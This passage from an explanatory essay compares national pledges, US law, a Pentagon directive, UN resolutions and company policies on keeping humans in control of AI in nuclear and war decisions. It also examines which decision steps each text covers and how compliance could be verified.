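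Russia and Pakistan disagree about the phrase "meaningful human control". Russia objects to putting it into international agreements, arguing that international law has no clear definition of it. Pakistan supports the phrase, but presents such control as a commitment that "some states" have made and that all nuclear-weapon states should endorse, which is less direct than a promise about its own weapons.

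Several governments repeated their promises in 2026 around the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and obliges them to negotiate on disarmament. France's report recalled the 2022 paper. The Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", omitting the 2022 paper's words "all actions critical to". The shorter wording may mean the same thing, but it could also allow software to do most of the informing as long as one person reviewed the result. The conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so the parties agreed no common text on AI there.

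India returned to the subject in October, when its delegate told a UN committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but the promise still covers only the decision to use the weapons.

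### An act of Congress and a Pentagon directive

The United States has also put a version of the promise into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the existing principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A president cannot revoke an act of Congress as easily as a policy review. But "should not" is weaker than "must not", and the statement carries no penalty. It also applies to carrying out the decision, not to making it. An officer who authenticates the order and turns a key satisfies it, even if the president relied on information from AI.

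The main American rule for weapons in general is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix that level or require a human in the loop. A missile-defence crew, for example, might exercise judgement by choosing when to switch the system on, without approving each shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

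The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can change it without asking Congress. It governs weapons, so it does not apply to software that advises a general or a cabinet. It also excludes cyber operations, where an automatic counterattack could start a war.

### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva and a summit in Seoul

The UN General Assembly has adopted texts that cover more than most national promises do, but it can only recommend that states follow them. On 1 December 2025 it passed resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution calls for "human control and oversight" of every nuclear command system, whether or not it uses AI.

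The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six of the nine nuclear-armed states among the opponents: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, finds that no nuclear weapons state voted in favour.

Four of those six opponents had promised human control. Their votes do not prove that they have changed their minds, because the resolution also concerns disarmament. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that only the elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use. Still, the four voted against the only text that would apply human control to the whole command system.

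Resolutions on military AI in general passed more easily. In November 2024, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted its successor, resolution 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States now among the opponents. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes both texts as pioneering efforts to understand the possible consequences of military AI.

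Resolution 80/58 set up talks but no rules, and the participants had no mandate to negotiate. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the resolution describes the talks as "informal exchanges" and asks for a factual summary afterwards.

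Governments have also met outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first of which was held in The Hague in 2023. The second, in South Korea in 2024, produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the wording of the Western powers' 2022 paper, including "informing and executing". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. Pakistan therefore supported a broader promise there than in its own comments to the UN.

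### Which steps the words reach

The next table shows which steps toward a nuclear launch each of the main texts covers. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found "limited clarity" about governments' positions and about terms such as "human control", so the entries are based only on the wording of the texts.

| Text | Detection | Assessment | Options | Choice | Execution |
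|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| US, Britain and France, 2022; REAIM, 2024 | If critical | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical |
| US and China, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| India and Pakistan, own statements | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| US defence act, Section 1638 | No | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
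| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No | No | Autonomous weapons |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Yes | Yes | Inside the command system | Yes | Yes |

Under the US–China statement, software could assess the warning and draft the options, as long as a person made the final choice. Britain's strategy openly allows for this, since it promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

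The 2022 paper and the UN resolution are the only texts in the table that clearly cover the assessments behind a leader's choice, and the paper does so only for actions "critical" to informing that choice. A missile warning must count as critical, but it is much less clear whether the word covers a language model's summary of an adversary's motives, written for an intelligence agency a week earlier and copied into the president's briefing. It is also unclear whether the UN resolution covers that summary, because the agency's computers may not be part of the nuclear command system.

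Even for a missile warning, the promise requires a person to be involved but doesn't require that they have time or evidence. The officer who simply passed on "Attack: 96%" in the ten-minute example was in the loop. The standard definition, which the Arms Control Association takes from the Pentagon, also fits assessments poorly because they don't engage targets. In 2012 the Pentagon described systems that need an operator's "authorization to engage specific targets". A government would have to decide whether an officer is in the loop when they approve a summary, when they can see the reports behind it, or only when they have formed their own view.

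These texts cover almost no non-nuclear decisions to go to war. Suppose a cabinet orders a blockade because a forecasting system gives a 70 per cent chance that its neighbour will invade within a month. No nuclear weapon is involved and no weapon has fired by itself, so neither the nuclear promises nor Directive 3000.09 would apply. Erskine and Miller call this gap a "conspicuous blind spot" in the debate on international regulation.

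An older law, the UN Charter, already covers that decision. It forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, whether a minister relied on a spy, an ambassador or a computer model. But it does not specify how a government must reach its assessment, or require anyone to check the software. Resolution 80/58 is broad enough for states to raise the subject, though it has only led to a meeting.

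Automated self-defence may get more attention because it involves weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons that urged states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". A similar number of states supported the 2026 version, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. An eventual treaty could limit the drones and uncrewed ships that might start a clash, but it would probably do nothing about the advice a leader receives during one.

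### Limits in company rules and contracts

The companies that supply AI models can also set limits, and Erskine and Miller trace how several loosened strict ones. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, and removed both commitments in February 2025. Meta kept a formal ban on military and nuclear uses of its Llama models but allowed exceptions through partners with looser rules.

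OpenAI's change shows why a ban on weapons would do little here. A model that estimates whether a rival is bluffing is not a weapon, so a supplier could forbid all automated killing and still provide advice that leads to war. A contract would have to name strategic assessment to cover it, for example by requiring the buyer to test the model on crisis questions before using it for them.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell into a dispute over contractual limits on military use of the company's models. The dispute had evidently not kept Claude out of the war in Iran by March, when a Washington Post headline cited by Jensen and colleagues described the model as "central" to the American campaign "amid a bitter feud".

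A contract has an advantage over a government's promise because either side can take the other to court. But the supplier may be unable to see how a customer uses a model on a classified network, and a customer who dislikes the terms can look for another supplier. Another fair objection to leaving the matter to companies is that their managers answer to owners, whereas voters can remove a government that delegates too much to machines. Managers can also relax a rule when the market changes, as the record since 2024 suggests. A company knows more than its customer about how its model fails, which is a good reason to require it to disclose those failures but a weaker reason to let it decide what a military may do.

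### What a rival could check

Arms control has usually worked by counting physical objects such as missile silos, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. Neither method can show whether an officer in a warning centre writes down their own rating before the software displays one.

Inspectors could in principle check a particular program without reading it. They would record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's files that changes if anybody alters them, and compare it with one taken on a later visit. A match would show that the declared program was still on the declared computer, but not that other computers nearby were free of AI or that staff used the program as described. A government would be reluctant to grant even this access, because anyone who learns how a warning system works can more easily deceive it. The government could also install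 new software the day after the inspectors left.

Behaviour gives some clues. If a country's forces regularly answered a simulated attack within ten seconds, a rival could be fairly sure that nobody had deliberated. A five-minute response would not prove that someone had, because a machine might have delayed the order or an officer might have simply trusted a screen. Budgets, contracts and job advertisements also offer clues, though more in open societies than in closed ones.

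*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that governments recognise that international limits on AI are hard to verify, and manage the risks partly through limits they impose on themselves. A state's own auditors can enter the warning centre, read the procedures and interview the staff. Rivals would have to take the results on trust, but the state would learn whether it was keeping its promise. Legislators could require such an audit without a treaty.

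Promises not to automate launch may need less verification than the others. Leaders seldom want to give up power over their most important weapons, and a government that automated retaliation to deter its enemies would have to tell them about it, since a secret system could not deter them. A government might still keep such a system secret if its purpose, like Perimeter's, was to reassure leaders that retaliation would follow their deaths. These checks do not apply to software that rates warnings or drafts options, because a government gains from using it quietly and has little reason to announce it.

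Steps that give leaders more time are easier to observe than limits on software. An inspector can confirm that warheads are in a store 50 kilometres from their missiles. A treaty meant to protect human judgement might therefore work better if it regulated the weapons' readiness rather than the software.

### What a narrow promise is worth

Scharre and Depp had called for China and the United States to affirm human control. After the two countries did so, the pair described the result to War on the Rocks as a "valuable first step", with much work still to do. The case for it is partly diplomatic. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy", so even one shared sentence gives negotiators something to build on. Officials on both sides can also cite it if a colleague or contractor proposes automating the decision. Such a promise is also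 easier to obtain before anyone has built the system it forbids. RSIS similarly regards resolution 80/23 as a platform for further dialogue, despite the votes against it.

McGuire's account of how the American promise began supports the opposite case. When he suggested it at the White House in mid-2021, defence officials found it strange and wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks it got into the policy review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". If nobody intended to let AI make those decisions, the promise gave up very little. McGuire himself wants AI throughout the rest of the nuclear command system, and the US–China statement would not prevent that. People who hear that humans are in control may not ask whether AI wrote the assessment those humans rely on.

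The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the UN resolution as a cautious step held back by rivalry and uneven commitments. The shared promise has not led to a second one so far, but two years is a short time in arms control, and the dialogue announced in September 2026 may still produce something.

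Both arguments can be right about different steps in the sequence. The narrow promise is worth having for the final choice, where a machine's error could be impossible to reverse. It does nothing for the assessment, and it does harm there if officials treat the matter as settled. The United States, Britain and France have already promised human involvement in every action "critical to informing" a nuclear decision. They could test their own sincerity by publishing a list of those actions, without waiting for China or Russia.
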